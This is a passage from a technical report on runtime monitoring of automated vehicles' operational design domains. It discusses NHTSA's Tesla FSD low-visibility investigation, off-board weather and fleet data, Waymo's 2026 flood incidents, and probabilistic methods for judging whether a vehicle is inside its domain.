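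Tesla developed this system when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in which the warning was missing or late. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception and the monitor failed together.

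The crashes can't be used to estimate how often the monitor and perception fail together. When perception fails but the monitor warns the driver in time, the driver usually takes over and nobody files a crash report. A collection of crashes will therefore consist mainly of joint failures, even if the monitor catches 99% of perception failures. The crashes do show that joint failures occur in ordinary glare and dust.

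Tesla began to develop an update to the system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it submitted its report of that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean that it would have prevented those three, and it would apparently have made no difference in the other six. In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) extends its concern to the updated system, estimates the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and adds six recent incidents for review.

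NHTSA believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly. Separately, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of possible delays in Tesla's crash reports, which Tesla attributed to a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed.

FSD is driver assistance, so a crash happens only if the driver also fails to intervene in time. But glare and fog impair human eyes as well as cameras, so the driver isn't an independent safeguard. A driver who receives no warning also has less reason to suspect a problem. An ADS has no supervising driver, so the same joint failure would leave the vehicle with even less protection.

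### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), whose definition of reduced visibility an earlier section discussed, contains 24 questions. One of them asks Tesla how long the system takes over each step between meeting an obscurity, such as a dust cloud, and handing control to the driver:

1. from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
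2. from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
3. from first detection until any alert to the driver
4. from the alert until the system disengages

At 100 km/h, the vehicle travels 28 metres during each second of delay in this process. A single detection rate would not show such delays, because glare recognised half a second before impact would still count as detected.

The same question asks Tesla to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that the system "cannot recognize". This is the right thing to ask about any domain monitor, though Tesla can list only the conditions it knows about. Another question asks for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

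NHTSA also requests the number of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of Tesla's "vision failsafe", and how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training and test data contain. It asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real cases. Raising an alarm threshold usually reduces false alarms but adds misses.

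In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes could make the alert less useful even when the detection is correct, particularly to a driver who isn't looking at the screen.

Even complete answers might not show how strongly the failures depend on each other. A failsafe that misses 5% of foggy scenes might miss them at random, or mainly when FSD has also lost the car ahead. To tell which, NHTSA would need separate counts for scenes where perception worked and scenes where it failed.

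Tesla had until 12 August to answer the question about timing and unrecognisable conditions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight other questions, including those on false alarms and Tesla's newer camera processing. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, describes the investigation but reports no outcome.

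The answers may also remain secret. During the first stage, Tesla asked that the marked parts of a submission be kept confidential "in perpetuity". NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another response that has no public version.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla says better processing can overcome the cameras' weaknesses. In an April 2025 earnings call, it described a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the driving software receives the sensor's raw brightness readings. Ordinary image processing compresses very bright areas, so a car that would be invisible in the finished image could still be detectable in the raw readings.

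This could help, but physics limits how much. Suppose a camera pixel collects 10,000 photons from the road, and a neighbouring pixel collects 9,000 from a car. Photon counts vary randomly by about their square root, here about 100, so the difference of 1,000 is ten times the noise. If glare adds 90,000 photons to each pixel, the noise rises to about 316, and the difference is only about three times the noise. If the pixels can record no more than 50,000 photons, both give the same maximum reading and the car can't be distinguished from the road.

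Fog also limits how much range better software can add. In fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre, software that needed only half as much contrast would gain ln 2/0.03, or 23 metres. That is useful, but a car at 100 km/h needs 112 metres to stop at 0.4 g.

NHTSA cites no test results in support of Tesla's claim about glare. In July the agency asked for technical descriptions, test results and a list of the software versions that use photon counting. It also asked whether photon counting would have improved object detection in each crash. Another question concerned Elon Musk's reply to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

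Musk has also argued that adding a second kind of sensor can make perception worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his post saying that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, once the cameras were good enough. He added that humans drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution. The noise objection has some force for driving. If a radar echo from a metal bridge looks like a stopped car, the software has to choose which sensor to trust and may brake unnecessarily.

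The objection is weaker for monitoring, because a monitor can use the disagreement without deciding which sensor is right. The developer could keep radar out of the steering and braking decisions and use it only to check the camera's range, as in the method of Gabb and colleagues. False radar echoes would still cause some false exits, but requiring several disagreements over a few seconds should prevent many of them.

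NHTSA's letter also mentions an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. The title is suggestive but doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers found.

Tesla's main public evidence for FSD's safety is its overall crash rate. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas that people drive with active safety features. These figures combine miles driven in good and bad visibility. If 1% of a car's miles were in poor visibility and it crashed ten times as often there, its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than if visibility made no difference.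 Drivers may also switch FSD off when they notice fog. So even accurate figures could provide almost no evidence about joint failures.

### Reducing the dependence

Radar can remove some shared causes of failure because glare doesn't affect it and fog barely weakens it. With a radar check, the monitor also doesn't have to recognise a dust cloud that was missing from its training data, because a vehicle that appears on radar but not in the camera image is evidence of a problem. Lidar helps less in fog because it also depends on light, but it works in darkness because it emits its own.

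Heavy rain, snow and spray can defeat several kinds of sensor at once. A truck can throw water over the camera, lidar and radar together, and wet snow can cover all three. In the tests from the section on dirty sensors, radar detected the fewest points on a car in heavy rain. Mounting the sensors in different places and giving them separate washers and heaters helps, but one storm can still defeat them all.

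Suppose radar would reveal 80% of the joint failures in fog, glare and dust, but only 20% of those in heavy rain, snow and spray. If the two groups of failures are equally common, adding radar halves the joint failure rate in the earlier example, from 3 to 1.5 parts in 10,000. Four-fifths of the remaining failures then occur in rain, snow and spray. A developer who tested the improved vehicle only in fog would find an 80% reduction and overestimate the overall benefit, which is 50%.

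A separate data path makes a software crash or a fault in the driving network less likely to disable the monitor too. The monitor can take the camera's readings before the driving network processes them, and run on its own processor and power supply. It can also calculate contrast with a physical formula, such as Koschmieder's law, which doesn't depend on training data. But mud on a shared lens affects both paths, and the formula works poorly in uneven snow and spray.

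A vehicle can test its driving perception directly by checking whether it detects landmarks that are on the map, even if the monitor doesn't recognise the weather. Several missed road signs in a row suggest that perception is failing, so this check is most likely to raise an alarm when perception is at its worst, which is when monitor A is least likely to raise one.

Snow weakens this check because it covers signs. A working detector that finds 80% of the signs within its range misses three in a row with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If snow hides 60% of the signs, the detector finds only 32%, and the probability rises to 0.68³, or 31%. The developer must then accept many false exits or wait for more evidence. Spray from a truck can cause the same problem by hiding signs from a working camera. Signs are also easier to detect than dark cars, so this check can't replace the comparison with radar.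 Information from outside the vehicle isn't affected by its dirty lenses, but it has delays and gaps.

### Measuring the dependence

To measure the dependence, a developer has to find cases in which perception failed and count how many the monitor missed. The table gives invented results for 10,000 recordings made in bad conditions, with each condition as common in the recordings as it would be among the bad conditions the vehicle meets on the road.

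| | Monitor reported an exit | Monitor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception worked | 8,910 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Perception failed | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,610 | 390 | 10,000 |

The monitor's overall miss rate is 3.9%. If its misses were independent of perception, it would miss about 39 of the 1,000 perception failures, but it misses 300. A test report that gave only the overall rate would not show these 300 cases, which are the most dangerous in the table.

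The developer needs an independent reference to establish when perception failed. Having a person review the camera's video isn't enough, because fog that hides a car from the software can hide it from the reviewer too. The reviewer would then label the road as empty, and the joint failure would count as a success. On a test track, the car ahead can record its own position by satellite, and a transmissometer can measure the fog. On public roads, the developer could add a radar that neither the monitor nor the driving perception uses. If heavy rain degraded that radar too, the developer would have to exclude the recording or check it another way.

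The developer should also define both kinds of failure before the test. Perception might count as failing if it doesn't detect a vehicle while the car still has room to stop. A warning from the monitor that comes too late for the car to respond should count as a miss, as it would for several of the Tesla crashes.

In the aviation study from the previous section, the domain, distribution and model-scope monitors each accepted 77% to 80% of the runway detector's wrong outputs. The detector produced 202 wrong outputs per 1,000 images. If the monitors' misses were independent, all three would have accepted about 100 of these, and they accepted 105. Each monitor was weak, but they therefore failed almost independently of one another.

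Simulated fog makes it easier to collect failures, but if developers use one fog model to train both components and to create the test, the test can't reveal errors that both components learned from that model. Developers therefore need many real recordings. Even if the monitor caught all of 300 independent perception failures, developers could conclude only that its miss rate in such cases was below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If perception failed once in 100 hours of ordinary driving, collecting 300 failures would take 30,000 hours, so test drivers would have to go looking for fog, low sun and spray.

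## Using weather, road and fleet information from outside the vehicle

Off-board information, which comes from outside the vehicle, can cover places the car's sensors can't reach, such as the far side of a hill. It can also come from sources that still work when the car's own sensors don't. Spray that covers every sensor on the car doesn't affect a weather station 20 kilometres further along the road. But off-board information always describes an earlier moment, and often a place some distance from the car.

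An ADS usually has more ways to respond if information arrives early, as CEDR points out. A car warned of dense fog 20 kilometres ahead can take another road, but one warned only 200 metres before the fog can do little except brake.

### What each source can supply

Weather services issue forecasts hours ahead and alerts for whole districts, which rarely identify the street that will flood. Weather radar gives more detail, but it measures rain in the air. At 100 kilometres from the radar, a beam one degree wide is about 1.7 kilometres across. If the beam points half a degree above the horizon, its centre is about 1.5 kilometres above the ground at that distance, partly because the Earth curves. Drops falling from that height at 6 m/s take about four minutes to reach the road, and a wind of 10 m/s carries them about 2.4 kilometres sideways in that time. Radar also can't measure the depth of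 water on the road, which depends partly on the drains.

Roadside weather stations measure conditions close to the road, but only at one point. Kulmala and colleagues give their average spacing as about 50 kilometres, or more where bad weather is rare. If stations were evenly spaced at that distance, a fog bank one kilometre long in a random place would have a 2% chance of covering a station. Road authorities improve these odds by putting stations in valleys prone to fog and on bridges that freeze early.

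| Source | Spatial detail | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and alerts | Usually a district | Forecasts come hours ahead, but an alert may come after flooding begins | Nearly everywhere |
| Weather radar | 1–2 km at a distance of 100 km | Often 5–10 minutes | Wide, with gaps behind mountains |
| Roadside weather stations | Single points, about 50 km apart | Target of 5 minutes for a critical change | Main roads and known trouble spots |
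| Road-authority messages | 0.5–10 km, with a target of 100 m for weather | About 10 minutes for many events, with a target of 5 for weather | Roads the authority chooses to cover |
| Other vehicles | About 10 m | 0.1 seconds to 2 minutes | Roads that equipped cars have just used |
| Fleet operations centre | Depends on its inputs | The inputs' delay plus the time to decide | The fleet's service area |

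Kulmala and colleagues set the targets for around 2035, when they expect enough connected vehicles to supply the data. Services would have to meet the time limits in 95% of cases.

*Digital road infrastructure and connectivity* cites 2021 findings by the German motoring club ADAC that the delay in warnings between cars depends on the manufacturer. A car at 100 km/h travels about 3 metres during a 0.1-second delay but 3.3 kilometres during a two-minute delay, which would make a warning about the end of a traffic jam far too late. Most manufacturers also charged for the service after one to three years, so a car with the right equipment may not be receiving warnings.

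### The effect of delay

A rain cell moving at 50 km/h travels about 8 kilometres in ten minutes. Suppose a ten-minute-old report places the cell 25 kilometres ahead of a car's current position, and the car and the rain are moving towards each other, the car at 100 km/h. The rain is now about 17 kilometres away, and the car will meet it in less than seven minutes. A monitor that assumed the rain was stationary would calculate 15 minutes.

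The monitor can correct for this by projecting the cell's position forward along its recent track. If the assumed direction is wrong by 20 degrees, the predicted position after ten minutes is off by about 3 kilometres. The correction also can't account for a new shower, or for fog that forms where the last report showed clear air.

The targets for weather information allow 20 minutes between routine updates and five minutes for reporting a critical change. These are much looser than the one-minute updates that the TM4CAD project's own advice implies for visibility. A car at 100 km/h travels 8.3 kilometres in five minutes, so even if road authorities meet the targets, a vehicle with a visibility limit will still have to measure visibility itself. The outside report is useful mainly for deciding, well before the vehicle reaches fog, whether to continue on that road.

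### Grip and hazard reports from other vehicles

A car that detects ice only by slipping on it can still warn the cars behind. Kulmala and colleagues expect connected vehicles to locate slippery stretches more precisely than roadside equipment.

Most shared reports would contain little information about available grip, because normal driving establishes a lower bound on the friction coefficient of at most about 0.2. A hundred such reports from one bridge don't raise that bound, so a monitor that requires 0.4 can't determine whether the bridge provides it until a car brakes hard or begins to slip there.

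Such reports may be rare. Suppose 600 cars an hour cross the bridge, 5% of them share grip data, and one in 20 of those uses enough grip for a good estimate. A useful report arrives every 40 minutes on average. At night, with 60 cars an hour, the interval is nearly seven hours. Reports would come more often once the bridge froze, because cars slip more easily on ice, but the first car to slip would have no warning.

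A correct report from one car can also mislead another. In Svendenius's tests, snow gave a friction coefficient of 0.40 with a winter tyre and 0.26 with a summer tyre. If the ODD requires at least 0.3, a car on summer tyres that relies on a report from one on winter tyres will not detect that it has left the ODD. A shared report should therefore include the tyre type, the time, the place, and whether the figure is an estimate or only a lower bound.

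Reports of visible hazards, such as a stopped vehicle or floodwater, are easier to transfer between cars because they depend less on the tyres. But the receiving car still has to determine whether the hazard puts it outside its own ODD, since water that a truck can cross may stop a small car.

### TM4CAD's distributed ODD awareness

Kulmala and colleagues propose a framework called distributed ODD attribute value awareness. The vehicle measures some attributes itself, receives others from outside, and compares all of them with its ODD. A roadside station might supply the visibility in a fog bank, a traffic management centre the speed of traffic ahead, and a contractor the location of road works.

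Information from outside the vehicle is most clearly useful for a feature that is allowed to drive only in traffic jams. The car's sensors can't detect the end of the jam until the car reaches it, which leaves little time to hand over to the driver. A traffic centre can send that location earlier. It can also report a jam ahead, but the feature doesn't switch on until the car's own sensors confirm the slow traffic.

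For road works, the project calls for locations accurate to 10 metres and, in the most advanced cases, a recommended path accurate to 10 centimetres. Some systems could then follow the path and stay inside their ODD. Others would still have to hand over to the driver, but could request this well before reaching the road works.

The framework lets the vehicle judge whether it is within its ODD, because the same depth of snow affects a truck, a four-wheel-drive car and a light hatchback differently. The NDS Association, which develops a standard for digital map data, instead describes a map attribute called DRIVING_AUTOMATION_CLEARANCE that lets an off-board system grant or withhold permission for automated driving on a stretch of road. This is simpler for the vehicle, but the monitor can't check a permission against its own sensor readings. If the system sends "visibility 90 metres" instead,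 the monitor can check that figure when the vehicle reaches the stretch.

Kulmala and colleagues want the developer and the road operator to reach an agreement before the developer relies on the framework. The developer defines the ODD and lists the attributes it needs and their minimum quality. The operator lists what it can supply, where, from what date and how accurately. If the lists don't match, the developer has to add sensors or narrow the ODD, or the operator has to invest in more equipment. The developer and operator also need a common data format. European traffic centres widely use DATEX II, but its data model doesn't yet suit ODD attributes.

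Kulmala and colleagues expect vehicles to rely entirely on their own sensors in the near term, because the infrastructure isn't ready, and to combine sensor data with outside information later. They don't expect any vehicle to rely entirely on outside sources. The vehicle remains responsible for what it does, whatever information it receives.

### Waymo's floods in 2026

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and adjusts its service using forecasts, official alerts and live weather conditions. On 25 December 2025, an early-morning flash flood warning gave Waymo time to pause its San Francisco service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In 2026, its cars got caught in floodwater in three cities, for different reasons.

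On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports, but nobody was hurt.

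The car had detected the hazard, so the failure was mainly in its response. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping. On the day of the incident, before the recall, Waymo had narrowed the system's ODD to exclude more of the conditions in which such roads might flood. These interim limits, set through weather-related controls and map changes while Waymo developed a permanent remedy, probably made the fleet more dependent on timely weather information.

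A month later, in Atlanta, that information came too late. At about 6 p.m. on 20 May, another empty car got stuck on North Avenue, with water almost to the top of its wheel wells, according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in metro Atlanta after ride gets stuck* (2026). Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Waymo's other internal triggers hadn't taken effect either. Debris in the storm drains had made the flooding worse, and a rain forecast could not have predicted that.

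The late alerts don't fully explain what happened, because the car could still have detected the water itself. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which doesn't show whether it detected the water too late, misjudged the depth or responded badly. A second car took a journalist, Rachael Knudsen, through one pool of water and into another a few minutes later. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), she says it didn't slow as much as she expected. In the same report, Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explains that cars generally lack the equipment to measure a puddle's depth precisely.

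Waymo then paused its Texas service because storms were forecast, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026), though it soon resumed in some of them.

Before a storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo had tracked it for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city centre received 58.7 millimetres of rain that day, compared with an average of 66 for the whole of November. At least five of the remaining cars still got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor, and Waymo paused the whole service at about 11 a.m. Remote operators needed half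 an hour to move one of the cars into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another that stopped in a flooded crosswalk, forcing other drivers to go around it.

| Event | Sensing | Response | Outside warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | The car detected potentially impassable water | It slowed down but drove in | The recall filing mentions none |
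| Atlanta, 20 May | Unclear, and depth is hard to measure | One car stopped in the water and another entered water repeatedly | Official alerts and internal triggers came too late |
| San Francisco, 18 November | Unclear | Cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked traffic | Waymo tracked the storm and reduced the fleet, but paused it only later |

An earlier alert might have kept the San Antonio car off that road, but it wouldn't have corrected the software's response to water. In Atlanta, the cars needed to recognise dangerous water without an alert. In San Francisco, part of the problem was that the forecast covered the whole city and didn't identify which streets would flood. Removing some of the cars reduced the number at risk, but the rest still had to detect flooded streets themselves.

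Five days later, Waymo stopped its whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived. Waymo had discussed the forecast with the city for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping early was the safer way to deal with floods, although a pause also takes cars off streets that stay dry.

### When no warning arrives

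The absence of an alert is evidence of safety only to the extent that an alert would already have arrived if there were danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a street has a 1% chance of being flooded during a storm. Alerts arrive in time for 80% of floods, and also cover 10% of the occasions when the street doesn't flood. If there is no alert, the probability of a flood is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.2%.

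In the first minutes of a sudden downpour, the weather service may have had time to issue alerts for only 10% of floods. The 0.2 in the formula then becomes 0.9 and the probability stays at 1%, so the lack of an alert adds no information. This was roughly the situation in Atlanta.

A car may also receive no warning because the service has stopped working. Kulmala and colleagues recommend 99% availability, which still allows 88 hours of failure a year. They don't count routine short breaks at quiet times, which are often at night, when fog and frost tend to form.

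The service should therefore send regular, timestamped measurements even when conditions are good. A message that visibility at a station was two kilometres at 08:14 is evidence about that place and time. If the messages stop, the monitor can detect that its information is getting old, which it could not do if the service sent only warnings.

### Shared blind spots, errors and forgeries

Reports from cars in the same fleet are less independent than they appear. If every car has the same software and tends to underestimate the depth of muddy water, 50 cars may all wrongly report that a street is passable. Reports from another manufacturer's cars or a roadside depth gauge would be a better check than more reports from the same fleet. If the operator pauses the fleet, the parked cars can't report whether the streets have cleared. Before resuming service, the operator has to rely on other sources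 or send out a few cars with people at the wheel.

Road-authority messages also contain errors. Even the 2035 targets allow 8% of published weather events to be wrong. Under those targets, the service must publish at least 90% of real events with the correct type, time and place, and may miss 5% completely. The remaining 5% would presumably appear with some error, such as ice reported on the wrong stretch of road.

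Kulmala and colleagues recommend protecting against forged messages with certificates from a European security system for connected vehicles. With a digital signature, the car can check which certified device sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether the content is true. A station with a broken sensor will sign a wrong reading, and so will a genuine device that an attacker has taken over.

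The monitor can limit the damage from forged reports by giving outside warnings more weight than outside reassurance. A report of fog can make it signal an exit, but a report of clear air can't overrule the car's own measurement of fog. A forged all-clear then can't change the monitor's judgment of attributes that the car can measure. A forged warning still causes false exits, possibly across a whole fleet. The operator therefore needs a quick way to check warnings against other sources, counting two weather apps that use the same station as one source.

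This rule doesn't help with attributes that the car can't measure. If the ODD excludes icy roads, only outside information can establish in time that there is no ice around the next bend, and a false report could cause the car to miss that it has left its ODD. The developer could require two independent reports, or use a stricter limit that the car can check itself, such as the ban on wet roads when the temperature is near freezing.

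### Connectivity as a condition of the domain

A vehicle that needs outside information to check its ODD also needs a working connection. Kulmala and colleagues describe connectivity as an implicit ODD requirement, which may include limits on delay and signal strength. The developer should write these limits down and add a maximum age for each kind of report. If a report is valid for five minutes, a car that loses its connection at 100 km/h can travel at most 8.3 kilometres before the report expires. A 10-kilometre stretch without coverage would therefore take the car outside its ODD even if the weather stayed good.

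The vehicle can prepare for mapped gaps in network coverage by choosing another route or arranging a handover before it reaches them, but it can't prepare this way for a sudden network failure. A storm may cut the power to mobile masts and roadside stations just when their information is most valuable. Backup batteries help, as does storing the latest forecast in the car, but a stored forecast goes out of date.

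A good signal is also of limited use if the people or computers at the other end can't keep up. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. The company's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 such junctions, according to TaxiPoint. But they sometimes requested confirmation first, and a surge of these requests slowed their decisions and added to the congestion.

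The same could happen if many cars sent requests about flooded streets at once. Suppose an operations centre can answer 20 requests a minute and receives 30. After 15 minutes, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait seven and a half minutes. If the vehicle needs an answer within one minute to stay inside its ODD, the monitor has to track how long the centre is taking to reply as well as whether the connection works.

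## Estimating whether the vehicle is inside its domain

An ADS may have a visibility estimate from its camera, a temperature from its thermometer and a five-minute-old report from a road station. Its domain monitor has to combine them into one estimate of whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. The simplest way is to translate the written ODD into a program that compares each measurement with its limit.

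### Compiling an ODD into a runtime check

*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, does this for aircraft. One example is a drone from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) whose camera software detects people on a landing spot. The ODD limits match the conditions in which the team recorded the training images: an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees. People would appear too small in the image from higher up.

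The translation has three steps:

1. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical modelling tool, which exports them as a text file. The file can also hold warning limits, such as 25 and 45 metres for altitude.
2. A script turns each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. A trigger is a condition, such as "altitude above 50", that RTLola checks against the incoming data.
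3. The engineer matches each attribute in the model with a variable in the drone's log.

The third step is manual, and mistakes in it can be hard to notice. The ODD gives altitude above the ground, but the drone logs it in millimetres above sea level. The example triggers fire below 200 metres and above 230, which fits an ODD of 20 to 50 metres above the ground at a test site 180 metres above sea level. At a site 160 metres above sea level, the same triggers would permit heights of 40 to 70 metres above the ground, so the monitor would not flag flights between 50 and 70 metres, which are outside the ODD. Torens and colleagues suggest measuring altitude relative to the first entry in the log, which would prevent this error on level ground.

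The monitor detected an altitude violation in logs from real drone flights. It was also run on logs from a simulated Boeing 737 that was deliberately steered past its limits. RTLola specifications can also run on board during a flight.

These tests used only attributes that an aircraft measures directly. The developer can add a rule that defines a concept like "light rain" by droplet size and rain rate, but the vehicle then has to measure both. Torens and colleagues conclude that if the vehicle has no suitable sensor, or the sensor fails, it can't tell whether it is inside its ODD and so can't safely use the learned component.

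### True, false or unknown

A trigger that compares one number with one limit ignores measurement error, but the monitor can allow for it by using an interval of possible values, as in the earlier examples of traffic density and grip. A condition is true if every value in the interval is permitted, false if none is, and unknown otherwise. If the minimum visibility is 150 metres, an estimate of 160–200 metres makes the condition true, 90–130 metres makes it false, and 130–180 metres leaves it unknown. A missing reading also leaves the condition unknown, because any value is possible.

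If the ODD is a plain list of conditions, the vehicle is outside it if any condition is known to be false and inside it if all are known to be true. Otherwise, it is unknown whether the vehicle is inside.

Many ODDs are more complicated than a list. Take the feature that may drive at up to 100 km/h on a dry road and 70 km/h in rain:

(dry ∧ speed ≤ 100) ∨ (rain ∧ speed ≤ 70)

The ∨ sign means "or". Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and can't determine whether it is raining. A monitor that evaluates each bracket separately gets "unknown" for both, so it reports that membership is unknown. But the car is inside its ODD whether or not it is raining. Bollig's definition of a verdict avoids this mistake by counting a property as true if it holds in every case consistent with the observations. The monitor should therefore evaluate the whole specification for each possible combination of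 values and report "unknown" only if the answers differ.

The developer also has to choose how wide the intervals are. If each of ten intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten do. Raising that chance to at least 99%, even if the errors are dependent, requires 99.9% intervals. If the errors are normally distributed, these are about two-thirds wider than 95% intervals, so the monitor will report "unknown" more often.

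### Ten conditions at 99%

If the domain requires at least 150 metres of visibility, estimates of 149–200 metres and 100–151 metres both give a result of "unknown", but the first is much more likely to meet the requirement. Probabilities can express this difference.

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes, and the monitor estimates that each is 99% likely to be within its limits. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are within limits is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If nobody knows how they depend on one another, the monitor can only establish a range:

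1 − 10 × 0.01 ≤ P(all within limits) ≤ 0.99

The range of 90% to 99% comes from how often the attributes are outside their limits at the same time. In 1,000 moments with the same readings, each of the ten attributes is outside its limits in 10. If no two are ever outside at the same moment, the vehicle is outside its ODD in 100 moments, so it is inside 90% of the time. If all ten are always outside together, it is outside in only 10 moments, so it is inside 99% of the time.

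Weather attributes often exceed their limits together, because one storm can bring rain, poor visibility, spray, standing water and low grip. Suppose five of the ten attributes depend on the weather, and there is a 1% chance that the vehicle is in a storm. Each of the five has an 80% chance of exceeding its limit in a storm and a 0.2% chance otherwise. Each attribute is still about 99% likely to be within its limit, but the probability that all five are within their limits is 98.0%, compared with 95.1% if they were independent. Including the other five attributes, which are independent, the probability that the vehicle is inside its domain is 93.2%.

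Assuming independence makes the monitor slightly too pessimistic here, but it makes the monitor too optimistic about whether two dangerous conditions will occur together. If poor visibility and low grip were independent, both would exceed their limits 0.01% of the time. In the storm example they do so 0.64% of the time, 64 times as often. If a vehicle's plan for stopping in fog assumes normal grip, that assumption could therefore be wrong far more often than the developer expects.

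The dependence between attributes also affects how the monitor should respond to new information. If a reliable alert confirms the storm, the probability that all five weather attributes are within limits falls to 0.03%, even though no sensor on the car has taken a new reading. A monitor that treats the attributes separately might lower the probability that rain is within limits but leave the probability for grip at 99%.

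Measurement errors can be dependent too, since one dirty lens can distort several estimates at once.

### Updating the estimate over time

Single readings are noisy, so the monitor should also use earlier ones. A filter does this by first adjusting the previous probability for the chance that conditions have changed since the last reading, then using Bayes' rule to update it with the new reading.

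Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives a more general formulation. The monitor raises an alarm when

Σ d(σ) × μ(o | σ) × r(σ) > λ.

The sum runs over every possible history σ of the system and its surroundings. Here d(σ) is the probability of that history, μ(o | σ) is the probability that it produces the observations o, r(σ) is its risk, and λ is the alarm threshold. For an ODD, r can be 1 for histories that end outside it and 0 for the rest. Dividing the sum by the total probability of the observations then gives the probability that the vehicle is outside now. The number of histories grows exponentially with time, but in a simple model a filter has to store only the current probability of each state.

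A filter that skips missing readings can badly underestimate the probability that the vehicle is outside its ODD. Suppose camera software tries to estimate visibility every second. It fails 2% of the time inside the ODD but 40% of the time outside it, because dense fog hides the points it tracks. The monitor starts with a 1% probability that the vehicle is outside. If it skips the failures, the probability is still about 1% after two in a row. If it counts them as evidence, each failure multiplies the odds of being outside by 0.40/0.02, or 20, so the probability rises to 17% after one failure and 80% after two.

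The second failure is weaker evidence of fog if a loose cable caused both, so the filter needs a separate state for a broken camera. After ten failures in a row, a broken camera is a more likely explanation than fog, because the software in this example still produces an estimate 60% of the time in fog. But with a broken camera, the monitor has no current evidence about visibility. Its calculated probability of fog may return to the initial 1%, which only reflects how common fog usually is. If the ODD has a visibility limit and no other sensor can check it, the monitor should report that it is unknown whether the vehicle is inside the ODD.

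### Forecasting an exit

A filter estimates only where the vehicle is now, but a handover to the driver requires a forecast. In *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) extend the filter several steps into the future. They require the forecast to cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a safety margin, and give ten half-second steps as an example.

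Their simplest model assumes that the true value F of an attribute drifts at random, and that the sensor adds noise to it:

Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ, Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

G is the reading, V is the sensor noise and W is the drift in one step. The monitor uses this model to calculate the probability that the vehicle will be outside its ODD k steps later. It issues a standard warning if the probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one.

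The model has no trend, so its best forecast of visibility in five seconds is the current visibility, which can be a serious weakness in thickening fog. In this invented example, the filter estimates visibility at 180 metres and the ODD requires 150. The standard deviation is 10 metres for the noise and 5 metres per step for the drift. The last column adds a known trend.

| Time ahead | Probability of exit, no trend | Probability of exit, visibility falling by 5 m each second |
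|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4% | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 81% |

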